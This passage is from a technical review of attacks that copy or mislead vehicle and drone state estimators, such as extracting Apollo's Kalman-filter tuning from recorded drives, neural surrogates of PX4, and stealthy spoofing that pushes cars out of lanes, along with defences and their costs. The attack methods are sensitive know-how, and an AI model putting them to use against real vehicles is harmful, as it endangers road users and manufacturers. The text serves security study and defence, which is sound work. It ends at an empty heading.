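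The results for the full-access copy trained on local08 fit this explanation well, with errors of 0.37 and 0.42 metres on the two city drives and 0.91 and 1.18 metres on the two highway drives. But the other three copies made from inside the car do not show this pattern, and both command-only copies did better on highways than in the city. Timing may be part of the problem, but it can't be the only cause.

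The surrogate may also have received different inputs from Apollo's filter. Apollo's documentation page *Multi-sensor Fusion Localization* lists the module's inputs as lidar point clouds, raw satellite observations, the receiver's own position, IMU data and a localization map. The module therefore matches the scans to the map itself, whereas the surrogate needs lidar positions and headings that have already been computed. Zhang and colleagues write that they fed the KAIST sensor data to both filters, but they don't explain where the surrogate's lidar positions came from. If other matching software produced them, the two filters were working from different measurements, and no choice of $Q$ and $R$ could fully remove the resulting difference between their outputs.

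The copy's constant covariances are another likely cause if Apollo 2.5 recomputes $R$ for each measurement, as the filter in Baidu's paper does. Training on 25 seconds of driving would then fit the covariances to the conditions in those 25 seconds. If the satellite signal were clear during training but blocked by buildings during the test, the copy would give bad position fixes too much weight.

The anomaly filter, which corrects the estimate before it reaches the controller, probably contributes least to the copies' error. It comes after the estimator, so it should not affect the full-access attacker's copies, which were still off by 0.72 to 0.81 metres. At most it could explain the command-only copies' additional error, and it may not have been running, since the researchers used their own controllers.

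The error on the training data would help separate these causes, but the study reports it only for the Sola filter. If the surrogate could not match Apollo even on its 1,000 training measurements, its structure was inadequate. A low training error would mean that the fitted values did not work on other roads. The researchers could also have added an outlier test, a delay or a changing $R$ to the Sola filter, one at a time, and attacked each version with the plain surrogate. Because they know that filter's parameters, they could measure how much each feature reduces the attack's accuracy.

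### One vendor and an old version

The production results come from one version of one company's software. Zhang and colleagues considered Autoware, another open-source driving system, as a second target, but it used only lidar for localization by default. They had no vehicle to test the copies in. Apollo had already reached version 6.0 by the time of the study, but they expected the newer version to make little difference because the estimator's version number had only gone from 1.0.3 to 1.0.4.

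Apollo's release notes give some reason for doubt. They list a "new localization algorithm" in version 3.5 but don't describe it or indicate whether it replaced the older estimator. Version 10.0 brought further engineering changes to localization, as Gopal (2024) reported in the trade article *Baidu Apollo Open Platform upgraded to version 10.0*.

Apollo's more recent *Release 11.0* describes the largest documented change, in which localization combines satellite positioning with ground-station corrections, cameras, wheel rotation, and simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map while finding the vehicle's position in it. Apollo says the combination is accurate to centimetres even in underground garages and inside buildings, where there is no usable satellite signal. The notes do not specify whether a Kalman filter combines the sources. If one does, it needs a noise covariance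 for each added measurement and probably rules for switching between sources. TaskMaster's surrogate, which has 13 constants for an IMU, a satellite receiver and a lidar, would not model such a filter adequately.

The notes for the versions after 2.5 do not mention any publication of the estimator's source code. This is consistent with Baidu's reported decision to keep future versions closed, but it does not prove that the module in the current release is still closed. According to the documentation, users of the older module could change configuration files that describe where the sensors are mounted, such as the distance between the satellite antenna and the IMU. The documentation does not describe any of these files as holding noise covariances.

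### Reading the parameters directly

An attacker who can read $Q$ and $R$ from the program gets their exact values, has no identifiability problem and needs no surrogate controller. Reading the program could also reveal the outlier test and the rules that produce $R$, both of which a black-box attacker has to assume.

Zhang and colleagues spent five weeks trying this on Apollo's compiled file. Decompilers, which try to turn a program back into readable code, could not handle the file's many instructions that process several numbers at once. Tools that inspect a program while it runs did not reveal the values either, and the program's parallel threads made the analysis harder.

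The failed attempt is evidence that the file was hard for one academic team to read in 2022. It is a weak basis for judging how hard the same file would be for a determined reader in 2026. The team was mainly interested in a different attack, a company that expected to save years of tuning could spend far more than five weeks, and tools for analysing software have changed since then.

For production cars whose software is not public, the attacker would first have to get the file. Zhang and colleagues cite security research from 2017 and 2020 in which outsiders gained control of onboard systems in Tesla cars by exploiting Wi-Fi flaws. They still thought this route was unlikely to work, but they did not try it on a car. Zhang's thesis adds that values in the computer's memory would be very difficult to infer.

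A rival can run Apollo's compiled module as it is, which is simpler than reading its parameters or training a copy. Apollo's *How to Run MSF Localization Module On Your Local Computer* explains how to set up the multi-sensor fusion (MSF) module with recorded data. On local08, the researchers' best surrogate had more than ten times the module's error.

A rival might still want the parameters, because a compiled module is hard to adapt to other sensors and easy to recognize in a finished product. According to Apollo's documentation, the module also works only on x86-64 processors, the type used in most PCs, while Apollo as a whole has supported ARM processors since version 9.0. But for these purposes a rival would need parameters that reproduce Apollo's accuracy, and the extracted ones did not.

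The case for black-box extraction is therefore weak for Apollo, even if its file remains unreadable. The case is stronger in principle when a manufacturer releases no software, because watching a car may be the only option that doesn't involve breaking into it. An attacker would then have less to work with than the researchers, who could study the compiled file and run it at will. Their copies still missed their target accuracy by a factor of ten or more.

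## Experiments with neural-network surrogates on drones and learned controllers

*Requiem for a Drone* (Kim, Kara and colleagues, 2024) presents REQUIEM, a framework that trains ordinary neural networks to copy part of the extended Kalman filter in the PX4 flight controller. An extended Kalman filter handles nonlinear motion by linearizing the equations at each step. REQUIEM starts without any equations, whereas TaskMaster starts from the filter's equations and trains only 13 constants. The revised version of the paper, *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, adds the tests on real drones.

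### One correction in three pieces

REQUIEM copies only the correction that PX4 makes when a satellite fix arrives, and the real filter still does the prediction step. The input is 52 numbers that describe the filter just before the correction, and three networks each produce part of the result.

One network computes eight numbers, the innovations in velocity and position and their variances, and has 8,158 trainable parameters. The other two compute only the north components of the corrected velocity and position. They also receive output from the first network, and each has 28,652 parameters. Kim and colleagues divide the task this way because the whole filter may be too complex to learn and an attacker may need only some of its outputs. None of the networks computes the drone's orientation or sensor biases.

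### The learnability assumption

Kim and colleagues assume that the target is "learnable", which they define by a limit on how fast its output can change with its input. For a function $f$ and any two inputs $s$ and $s'$, there has to be a constant $k$ such that

$$\lVert f(s)-f(s')\rVert \le k\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

This condition, called Lipschitz continuity, only has to hold for the inputs that occur on the drone's missions. Kim and colleagues argue that safety-critical software normally meets it because its designers need to guarantee its behaviour, so the predictability that certification requires also makes the software easier to copy.

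The basic Kalman correction meets this condition. With one state, the corrected estimate is $x + \frac{P}{P+R}(z-x)$. Moving the fix $z$ by 1 metre moves the estimate by less than 1 metre. Changing $P$ changes the gain at a rate of $R/(P+R)^2$, which is never more than $1/R$, so small changes in $P$ cause only small changes in the estimate as long as $R$ is not close to zero and the innovation $z-x$ is not huge.

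An outlier test violates the condition. PX4's test has a default threshold of five standard deviations. With a predicted variance of 4 square metres and $R$ at 1, the filter accepts a fix up to 11.2 metres from the prediction and moves the estimate by as much as 8.9 metres, but a fix slightly further away doesn't move it at all. No constant $k$ satisfies the condition across that jump. Normal flights almost never reach the threshold, so a network trained on them would have little chance of learning where it is.

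The assumption also leaves open how much data the attacker needs. Trying every combination of ten values for each of 52 inputs would take $10^{52}$ samples. In practice, the networks can learn from far fewer because the inputs vary together during a flight and the correction is a fairly simple function of them.

### Recorded samples and queries

The researchers flew 20 simulated missions along random routes, 12 for training and eight for testing, and collected 2,275 samples. They then added random noise to the recorded inputs and ran PX4's own code on them to get the correct outputs. This expanded the data 35-fold, to 79,625 samples. Training took 16 hours for the innovation network and 24 hours for the velocity and position networks. Querying the target took up more than 99% of that time.

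For the tests on a real drone, the researchers used no such queries and recorded 94,543 samples in 155 flights. That is about 42 times as many samples as they recorded in the simulation, which roughly indicates how much the queries reduced the need for recorded data. The comparison is loose because the real drone flew indoors and got its position from motion-capture cameras instead of satellites. Some of the flights also tested early versions of the attack, so the data included the filter's response to false readings.

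### How well the networks learned

In a short section, Kim and colleagues assess how well the surrogates learned the target, using mean squared error on the eight test missions. They conclude that the networks succeeded but give no value for the error. The 2024 version plots the test error, which the researchers describe as close to zero after five passes over the data for the velocity and position networks, and low from the start for the innovation network.

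An error close to zero is weak evidence that the network has learned the correction, because a single correction usually changes the estimate very little. If a typical correction moves the position by 2 centimetres, a network that returned the predicted position unchanged would have a mean squared error of 0.0004 square metres, which would look like zero on most plots. Dividing the error by the size of the correction would show whether the network had learned the correction.

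The only published number that indicates how closely the surrogates matched the target is an error tolerance. While preparing the attack, the researchers kept retraining the surrogates until their error on each example was below 0.025. If that is a squared position error in square metres, a surrogate could be off by up to 16 centimetres. PX4's own average error in normal simulated flight was 2 to 6 centimetres.

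The researchers also copied the filter inside SAVIOR, a published detector of false sensor data, and report training and validation errors near zero. This filter was probably easy to copy. The surrogate received 170 numbers, which matches 12 for the state, 144 for its full covariance matrix, nine sensor values, four rotor commands and the time step. It output the north and east innovations, which are the measured positions minus the predicted ones. A network with only linear layers worked best. Because stacked linear layers are equivalent to one matrix, this surrogate may have learned little more than subtraction.

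In simulation, attacks using the PX4 copies moved the drone many metres off course without triggering its alarms. A real drone drifted about a metre before the researchers had to stop it near a safety net. These results are better evidence that such an attack can work with a rough copy than that the copies were precise. TaskMaster's copy of Apollo's filter was apparently too rough even for an attack, given the 7% success rate in Zhang's transfer test.

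### What a copy of the correction leaves out

Because REQUIEM uses the estimator's own inputs and outputs, it does not test recovery from a vehicle's commands. The copies also contain hardly any of the tuning that a car maker would want to protect, because $Q$ belongs to the prediction step, which REQUIEM does not copy, and the satellite noise variances are among the inputs. If the inputs also describe $P$ fully, as they seem to for SAVIOR, the textbook formula already gives the correction, and the only hidden information left for the network to learn is any special rules the designers added.

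The copy also cannot run by itself, because it needs a fresh predicted state from the real filter at every step. That input keeps its errors from building up. They could build up if the copy were combined with a prediction step and its output were fed back in. In a single-state filter with gain $K$, a constant error of $b$ in each correction would lead to a lasting error of $b/K$ in the estimate. With a gain of 0.2, an error of 1 centimetre per correction would grow to 5 centimetres. The tests on recorded missions would not reveal this because they compare one correction at a time.

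### Why networks worked here and not in the car study

Zhang's recurrent networks had to replace the whole filter and therefore learn what information to carry from one measurement to the next, whereas REQUIEM's networks receive that information as input. For SAVIOR, Kim and colleagues changed the software's interface so that the state and covariance it normally stores between calls became inputs. Each training sample can then be used on its own, so training doesn't have to pass gradients back through hundreds of steps.

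This also removes the difficulty with orientation, which Zhang blamed for the failure, because PX4's own filter handles orientation before the copied correction begins.

The amount of data also differed greatly. A standard TaskMaster sequence contains about 17 satellite fixes, while REQUIEM had 2,275 recorded corrections even before the queries. REQUIEM needed good values only for the innovations and for velocity and position in one direction, whereas a network that replaces the filter also has to get orientation and sensor biases right.

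The missing memory is probably the most important of these differences, but no experiment has separated their effects. Training Zhang's networks on as many samples as REQUIEM's, with and without the previous state as an input, would separate them. The size of the gap is also unclear because neither project published error figures for its networks.

### Extracting a learned controller

*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) studies attacks on neural-network controllers trained by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The attacker observes pairs of states and actions and tries to build a copy whose action differs from the target's by no more than $\psi$ in every possible state, including states the attacker has not observed.

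Observations alone can't guarantee that, so the attacker also needs side information. Sajid and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network's layout and can estimate, with bounded error, the total reward that any given set of weights would earn. This requires approximate knowledge of the reward function and the machine's dynamics.

The attack relies on training normally stopping where small changes in the weights no longer improve the reward. Before observing anything, the attacker estimates the slope of the total reward across a grid of possible weights. A solver then lists every region where the slope could be zero. Under the study's assumptions, at least one of the resulting candidates is close enough to the target. Once observations arrive, the attacker discards each candidate whose action differs from the observed one by more than $\psi$.

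| | Inverted pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Swing a pendulum up and balance it | Drive a weak car out of a valley |
| Allowed difference $\psi$ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidates before observation | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Observations per run | 150 | 150 |
| Candidates left, average of 25 runs | 4.24 | 6.13 |
| Candidates left, range | 1–13 | 2–23 |
| Largest error of the best candidate in one run | 0.037 | 0.463 |

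The observations eliminated more than 99% of the candidates but usually did not narrow them to one. In one mountain-car run, three candidates remained. All three stayed within the limit along the recorded path, but one exceeded it elsewhere. The limit was also loose, because actions in the standard version of that task range only from −1 to 1.

The side information has to be accurate. The attacker estimates each slope by changing one weight by a small amount $c$ and comparing the two rewards. If each reward can be wrong by $m$, the slope can be wrong by $2m/c$, which is $40m$ at the study's setting of 0.05. Many more candidates therefore pass when the model of the machine is poor. Sajid and colleagues do not state how large this error was in their experiments.

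The method would also be hard to apply to a large network. The pendulum controller had 11 parameters, so a grid with five values for each has about 49 million points. With 20 parameters, it would have about 95 trillion. This kind of search is far from feasible for networks the size of REQUIEM's surrogates, let alone one that drives a car.

A further problem for an attacker who sees only a car's commands is that the method requires the state the controller acts on, which is the estimator's hidden output. TaskMaster requires a workable controller to find the estimator, so an attacker who has neither the estimator nor a controller can't use either method to prepare for the other.

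| | TaskMaster, full access | REQUIEM | Sajid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Whole filter | One correction step | Controller |
| What the attacker sees | Sensor inputs and estimated states | Inputs and outputs of the correction | States and actions |
| Prior knowledge | The filter's equations | None of the filter's internal logic | Network layout, approximate reward and dynamics |
| Numbers to find | 13 | 8,158 to 28,652 per network | 11 for the pendulum |
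| Data | 1,000 measurements | 79,625 samples with queries, or 94,543 from real flights | 150 observations |

The two methods with small data sets both rely on detailed prior knowledge. REQUIEM uses much less prior knowledge and relies instead on more data and close access to the target.

### Misleading an estimator without copying it

Attackers who want to push a vehicle off course may not need a copy of its estimator. Researchers at Ohio State University made this case in two papers in late 2026. The October paper, *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026), describes an attack that learns only from recordings of normal driving. It moved a simulated car 2.51 metres out of its lane without alerting five intrusion detection systems. On a test bench that connected truck hardware to a real-time simulation, it changed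 the speed by about 8 kilometres per hour.

The November paper, *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), has the more useful comparison for judging how much extraction helps an attacker. It compares an attacker with no model of the estimator to one who knew the car's dynamics, the filter's gain and the innovation covariance. They displaced the car by 1.25 and 1.27 metres respectively, both enough to leave the lane, and set off about equally few alarms. Full knowledge of the filter, which is more than any extraction attack provides, therefore brought almost no benefit. The attack without a model also rated as much easier, by 13 points, under the vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434.

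Both attacks require the attacker to read and overwrite messages on the car's internal network, record long stretches of normal driving unnoticed, and strike in conditions similar to those in the recordings. Neither paper tests an attacker who can't write to the network, though a copy might still help such an attacker with planning.

The November comparison also used a simple car, a simulated 380-kilogram vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres per hour. Its filter had four states and fixed gains, and it did not have to weigh satellite fixes against lidar positions. When sensors disagree in a filter like Apollo's, the result depends heavily on $Q$ and $R$, so knowing them could make more difference there.

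Even this attacker approximates part of the filter, because a statistical formula fitted to the recordings predicts the next sensor reading much as the filter does. In a test on a linear system, the formula's prediction errors had a correlation of 0.99925 with the true innovations, and their variance was within 0.34% of the true value. Theory guarantees such a match for a Kalman filter whose covariances fit the real noise, so ud din and Ahmed could expect it. The match would not hold if a manufacturer had deliberately chosen other covariances.

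These results weaken the case for extraction as preparation for an attack on the vehicle, at least when the attacker already controls messages on its network. They do not affect the commercial motive for extraction. Sajid and colleagues note that a controller's parameters are often the main intellectual property, because they result from long and expensive modelling, training and testing. The same applies to a tuned estimator. A rival needs values of $Q$ and $R$ that it can put into its own filter and adjust for its own sensors. Neither a formula that predicts the next reading nor REQUIEM's networks provide those values.

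## Defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues devote one paragraph to defences and test none. They suggest that manufacturers encrypt a car's internal messages and have its control units erase the filter's parameters if they detect tampering. Control engineers have studied other defences in more depth. Most of these add noise, but usually to protect a machine's dynamics or current state. No experiment here tests a defence against TaskMaster, so each defence's effect on the attack is inferred from theory or related experiments.

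### Closing off the data

| Measure | Full-access attacker | Command-only attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticating internal messages | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Encrypting internal messages | Stops taps on the wires | Forces the attacker to bring sensors and measure the controls | No effect |
| Running filter and controller in protected hardware | Leaves only the commands visible | No effect | No effect |
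| Erasing parameters on tampering | Works only if the attacker has to open a unit | No effect | No effect |
| Never selling or lending the cars | Stops outsiders | Leaves passengers with their own sensors | No effect |

An authenticated message carries a code that proves who sent it and that nobody has changed it, but anyone on the line can still read it unless it is also encrypted. Authentication would therefore hinder attackers who overwrite messages but not those who only record them. Many cars have neither authentication nor encryption. According to ud din and Ahmed, CAN lacks authentication because of the computation it requires and the limited bandwidth.

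Encryption has similar drawbacks. A classic CAN message holds at most eight bytes of data, which is half a block of AES, the most widely used cipher. A manufacturer would have to either move to a network with longer messages or use AES in a mode that works on shorter pieces, which requires sender and receiver to stay synchronized. It would also have to manage keys for every control unit and give repair shops another way to read faults.

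*Encrypted control* lets a remote computer run a controller without seeing the data. In *Comparison and performance analysis of dynamic encrypted control approaches* (2025), the sensor readings stay encrypted on their way to the controller, and the machine decrypts the command just before the actuator applies it. The car's response to the command is still visible, so a passenger could record the steering by filming the wheel.

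Protected hardware is a processor whose memory other programs cannot read. If the filter and the controller both ran inside such a processor, the estimate would never leave it, and the full-access attacker would see no more than the command-only attacker. The 2022 results suggest a modest benefit, since the copies of Apollo's filter were only somewhat worse without the estimator's output. The real benefit could be larger, because the command-only attacker in those experiments probably had the target's own controller.

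Erasing the parameters protects them from someone who tries to read them out of a control unit, but it does little against extraction, which needs about 25 seconds of output and does not read the stored values. Recording that output with a clip on a wire or a lidar in a backpack would not set off the alarm that triggers erasure. A false alarm could also be dangerous, since a moving car that loses its filter's tuning may no longer be able to determine which lane it is in. The control unit would have to wait until the car was parked before erasing the parameters, and a workshop would then need a secure way to restore them.

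None of these measures affects a follower, who has no connection to the car. This gap matters less because the follower's copies were the worst in the study, even though the follower was given a noisy IMU signal that a real follower would not have.

### Why query monitoring does not apply

Zhang and colleagues discuss PRADA, a defence for online models that flags clients whose distribution of queries deviates from normal. RAND lists access controls and query limits as safeguards. All of these depend on the attacker having to query the owner's system, but someone who records a drive sends no queries. The recorded inputs also come from normal driving, so they would not look unusual.

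The nearest equivalent in a car would be a server through which the manufacturer supplies vehicle data to owners. The manufacturer could record who downloads what. But requesting data from one short drive is a normal use of such a server, and limiting users to less than 25 seconds of data would make it useless to everyone else.

### Noise in the commands

A manufacturer that can't hide the data can make them less informative, most simply by adding random noise. *System Design Approach for Control of Differentially Private Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that adding noise only to the reported output does not protect against an adversary with its own sensors. Noise on the control input does affect what such an adversary measures, because it changes the system's physical behaviour. Noise meant to protect against someone following the car, or a passenger measuring the steering wheel, therefore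 has to change how the car moves.

Averaging works against the defender. If each of $N$ samples has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the attacker's error shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

An attacker who drives for 42 minutes instead of 25 seconds collects 100 times as much data, which reduces the error tenfold. The manufacturer would need ten times as much noise to cancel this, which is 100 times the variance in the commands.

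The single-state car from earlier examples shows how much noise that is. The standard deviation is 5 centimetres for errors in its position fixes and 3.5 centimetres for errors in its measured motion. The filter's gain is 0.5, and each command shifts the car sideways by 0.8 times its estimated offset. Suppose the attacker sees the sensor readings and the noisy commands exactly and knows the controller. The commands from a surrogate with a gain of 0.6 would then typically differ from the target's by about 0.65 centimetres. To hide that difference, $s/\sqrt{N}$ has to be at least 0.65 centimetres.

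| Fixes recorded | Time at ten fixes a second | Noise needed in each command |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 6.5 cm |
| 1,000 | 1.7 minutes | 21 cm |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 65 cm |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 2.1 m |

Adding noise to the commands hides little from the attacker. With a gain error of 0.1, the attacker can still place $Q/R$ between about 0.27 and 0.9, when the true ratio is 0.5. The noise also makes the car wander around its line by roughly the amount added to each command. A filter accurate to 3.5 centimetres is of little use when the added noise moves the car by 21 centimetres. After three hours of recording, hiding the ratio would take enough noise to push the car out of its lane.

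Only the follower experiments tested TaskMaster with noise. They are little help here because the noise affected the sensor readings as well as the commands. The recordings also stayed at 1,000 measurements, so the results do not show whether a longer recording would have helped.

Better-designed noise can reduce the loss of performance. *Preserving Privacy of Finite Impulse Response Systems* (2017) constructs input and output noise that makes identification as inaccurate as possible while keeping that loss below a threshold. The output of a finite impulse response system is a weighted sum of a limited number of past inputs. A Kalman filter whose gains have settled to constant values comes close, because its weights on old readings fade quickly. Among methods for privacy against system identification, this one may therefore be the easiest to adapt to a filter, at least a simple one.

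In *Parameter Privacy versus Control Performance*, Ziemann and Sandberg balanced control cost against Fisher information, which measures how precisely anyone could estimate a system's parameters from the data. They found that the best noise is Gaussian with a variance that depends on the state, and that the best linear feedback law is the same as without a privacy goal. A designer could thus leave the controller alone and only add noise. But the result covers an adversary learning the dynamics of a linear system, and a car's dynamics are largely public.

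Adding noise need not reduce performance if the intended receiver can remove it. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) describes a privacy filter that adds a signal to the system's output to hide the system's model, and an extended controller on the machine's side that restores the original performance. For a car, this might protect data sent to a remote server. Like encryption, it would not stop an attacker from observing the car's movements, which have to stay free of added noise.

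### When noise helps the attacker

Noise in the commands also makes a machine move more, and engineers who want to identify a system often shake it on purpose. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, examined both effects. Their system has one state,

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + u_k + w_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is a random disturbance. The attacker sees every state and command, estimates $a$ by least squares, and then uses the estimate to send the controller fake sensor readings. The estimation error is

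$$\hat a - a = \frac{\sum_k w_k x_k}{\sum_k x_k^2} .$$

In one simulation, $a$ was 1, the disturbance had variance 1, and the controller cancelled the state at every step. Adding noise with variance 9 to the commands raises the state's variance from 1 to 10. The attacker can subtract the whole command, including the noise, so by the formula the attacker's error should shrink by a factor of about three.

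The simulated attacker nevertheless deceived the controller less often when the noise was stronger. Khojasteh and colleagues attribute this to worse learning, which is hard to reconcile with their formula if the attacker sees the noisy command. The noise also makes the fake readings larger, so the detector can catch smaller errors in $\hat a$, but in theory this should only roughly cancel the improvement in learning that the formula predicts. The cause of the drop is therefore unclear. Khojasteh and colleagues also warn that strong noise can speed up some learning algorithms.

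They do prove a benefit for a non-random signal that shrinks the predictable part of the state's movement. This lowers an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, but it increased the control cost in their numerical example. *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics* (2023) takes a related approach, designing control signals that prevent a passive observer from working out the dynamics by any method. A car can't keep to such signals for long, because it has to take bends and stop at lights.

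A fixed feedback law can hide information about a system's parameters. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) calls a change in those parameters invisible if it leaves the system's behaviour under that law the same. For example, if $x_{k+1} = ax_k + bu_k + w_k$ and the controller always uses $u_k = -Lx_k$, the data determine only $a - bL$. Random variation in the commands would let an observer separate $a$ from $b$.

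Something similar can happen with a filter's gain. When the filter predicts the car's movement from its own commands, the estimator gain $K$ and the controller gain $L$ are interchangeable, which is a natural protection. Now let the controller add noise $n_k$, so that $u_k = -L\hat{x}_k + n_k$, and let the filter use the full command in its next prediction. Eliminating the estimate gives

$$u_k = (1-K)(1-L)\,u_{k-1} - LK\,z_k + n_k - (1-K)\,n_{k-1} .$$

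Each noise value now appears in two successive commands, the second time multiplied by $1-K$. Once the other terms are accounted for, the remainders of successive commands therefore have a correlation of −0.4 if $K$ is 0.5 and −0.19 if $K$ is 0.8. An attacker who reads the commands exactly could measure this correlation and learn $K$, however weak the noise was, so adding noise to this car's commands would remove the protection it already had.

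Adding noise to the commands mostly protects a self-driving car's filter gain, because the filter predicts from the IMU. An attacker can infer this gain only from how the filter reacts to innovations, the differences between the position fixes and the filter's predictions. The noise moves the car, but the IMU and the position fixes both register the movement, so the innovations stay the same. The attacker therefore gets a better estimate of the controller gain and a worse one of the filter gain.

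This reasoning assumes a linear filter with a good IMU. In a full navigation filter, acceleration and turning help reveal the heading and the sensor biases, so extra movement could expose parts of the tuning that a steady drive would not. *Bidirectional Information Flow and the Roles of Privacy Masks in Cloud-Based Control* (2019) also found that privacy does not necessarily increase with the noise level. Before relying on this defence, a manufacturer would have to run an extraction attack on its own filter with and without the noise.

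### Coarser and later outputs

Rounding is a simple way to remove detail from the commands. Rounding a command to multiples of $d$ adds an error of about $d/\sqrt{12}$, as long as the command varies by more than one step. To match 21 centimetres of noise in the single-state car, the steps would have to be about 70 centimetres.

Researchers have designed better forms of rounding for related problems. In *Optimal Privacy-Aware Co-Design of Quantizer and Controller in Networked Control Systems*, Weng and Nekouei (2026) optimize a randomized quantizer together with the controller to hide private inputs to the system, and test the result on a simulated building. *Design of Privacy-Preserving Estimators Under Prior Information Exposure* (2026) comes closer to a vehicle's filter, because it chooses an estimator's gain together with the noise on the published estimate. But it protects a private variable,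 not the gain, from an eavesdropper who already knows the system's model.

A fixed delay offers no protection, since the attacker can shift one recording against the other until they match. A randomly varying delay behaves more like noise, and Apollo's parallel threads may already cause one. Deliberately adding such delays to the commands would make the car harder to control. Delaying a log file by a day would not make it less useful for training.

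Manufacturers have more freedom with data they send to others. Yu, Zhou and Yang (2025) developed a method that distorts shared data to hide sensitive parameters while limiting the harm to the provider's own control performance. A manufacturer could use a similar method on data it exchanges with a service partner. It could hardly do so with data that EU law entitles a car's owner to receive at the same quality the manufacturer has.

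### Changing gains and decoy tuning

Collecting more data lets an attacker average out noise but not a systematic distortion. *Privacy and Security in Network Controlled Systems via Dynamic Masking* (Abdalmoaty, Anand and Teixeira, 2022) shows in simulation that changing a networked control system's architecture can heavily bias the model an adversary identifies. Designers could try for the same effect by changing a filter's tuning.

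The mildest version varies the gain at random. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses time-varying parameters with an added nonlinear term to limit the information an interceptor receives about them. In the single-state car, switching the filter's gain at random between 0.4 and 0.6 raises the position error only slightly, from 3.54 to 3.63 centimetres. But it gives almost no protection, because the constant gain that best fits such a target is 0.5, the value the manufacturer wanted to hide.

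Adjusting the filter to match conditions is more promising. If a filter recomputes $R$ from the quality of each satellite fix and lidar match, as the one in Baidu's paper does, a surrogate with constant covariances can't reproduce it. The adjustment also makes the filter more accurate. It protects the filter only until attackers also model the rules for computing $R$.

A defender could also make the attacker learn something specific and wrong. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who wants to disturb a machine as efficiently as possible. Finding the best attack is a linear-quadratic problem like the one behind Apollo's steering regulator, but with the opposite aim. The adversary can measure the machine's state but doesn't know its dynamics, so it has to learn the attack from data. While the adversary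 is learning, the defender adds its own feedback, $u = \Lambda x$, which changes the dynamics. The adversary then learns the best attack for the altered dynamics, but the machine returns to its original dynamics when the defender switches the feedback off.

The feedback $\Lambda$ must steer the adversary towards a harmless attack without being too large. Fotiadis and colleagues express this as an optimization problem, solve it by iteration, and prove that the iteration converges under certain conditions. Because the defender changes the system itself, the result does not depend on which learning algorithm the adversary uses. In a one-dimensional example, the disturbed state decays at a rate of 1, and the strongest attack would make the system unstable. The defender raises the rate to 5.1 while the adversary is learning, and the adversary settles on a mild attack that leaves the original system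 stable.

They also simulated an aircraft whose adversary controls two actuators. The attack consists of ten gains, and deception reduced nine of them to less than 28% of their original values. The tenth stayed at 94%. The benefit depended on how aggressive the adversary was:

| Weight the adversary puts on saving effort | Disturbance without deception | Disturbance with deception |
|---|---|---|
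| 0.2 | Unstable | 0.00795 |
| 0.4 | 0.02284 | 0.00792 |
| 0.6 | 0.00823 | 0.00791 |
| 0.8 | 0.00806 | 0.00791 |

The disturbance here is the squared deviation of the aircraft's state, summed over time. In the main test, with a weight of 0.6, deception reduced it by only 4%, because the original attack did little harm.

The defender in this work needs to know the machine's dynamics, which a car maker does, and to have at least a rough idea of the adversary's objective. When the simulated adversary's true objective differed from the assumed one, the learned gains were still much smaller than without deception. The defender also has to know when the adversary is collecting data, and this assumption fails for a car.

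The equivalent for a filter would be a decoy tuning. If the single-state car ran with a gain of 0.8 while someone was recording, its position error would rise from 3.5 to 4.1 centimetres, and the attacker would recover a $Q/R$ of 3.2 instead of 0.5. The extra error would be worth accepting for a few minutes. But recording leaves no trace, so the manufacturer would have to leave the decoy on all the time, which would make it the car's actual tuning and give every customer the worse filter.

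A car could also disguise its estimate through its actions. *How to Protect Your Privacy?* (Lourenço, Mattila and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that chooses slightly worse actions so that an observer cannot reconstruct its belief about the state, while limiting how much performance it loses. *Optimal Unpredictable Control for Linear Systems* (2025) adds an optimized random component to the commands to hide future motion. Both methods protect the vehicle's state at a particular moment, which matters for a vehicle trying to avoid pursuit. A rival manufacturer, however, wants the estimator's fixed parameters and can average over many observations to estimate them.

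### Proving that a rival copied

A manufacturer that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. Owners of neural networks sometimes add a watermark by training the network to respond to a few secret inputs in an odd way that an independently built network would not share. A fingerprint serves the same purpose without changing the model. The owner looks for inputs on which the original already behaves unusually and checks whether the suspect model behaves the same way. The 2022 study covers neither method, so whether a mark in a filter would survive TaskMaster is untested.

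(In control engineering, a watermark usually means something else. Khojasteh and colleagues describe it as a secret random signal on top of the commands that helps a controller detect replayed sensor data. It proves nothing about who copied what.)

A Kalman filter can hold only a small watermark. The manufacturer could shift each of the 13 constants up or down by 5%, following a secret pattern. In the single-state car, a 5% change in $Q/R$ moves the gain from 0.5 to 0.508 and reduces accuracy by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. Since extraction is only certain to preserve the ratios between constants, the pattern would hold about 12 bits, and an unrelated filter would match it by chance once in 4,096 cases.

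The mark might survive an attack as accurate as the one on the textbook filter, where the average parameter error was about 1%. It would not survive the follower's attack, in which the parameters were off by a factor of five or more, and it probably would not survive an attack on a filter as complex as Apollo's. A rival would also erase the mark by retuning the copy for its own sensors.

To check for the mark, the manufacturer would need the rival's parameters. It could ask a court to order their disclosure, or buy one of the rival's cars and run the same extraction attack on it. Similar parameters without a mark would be weak evidence of copying, because two competent teams tuning for the same lidar and IMU should arrive at similar values.

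### Trade-secret law

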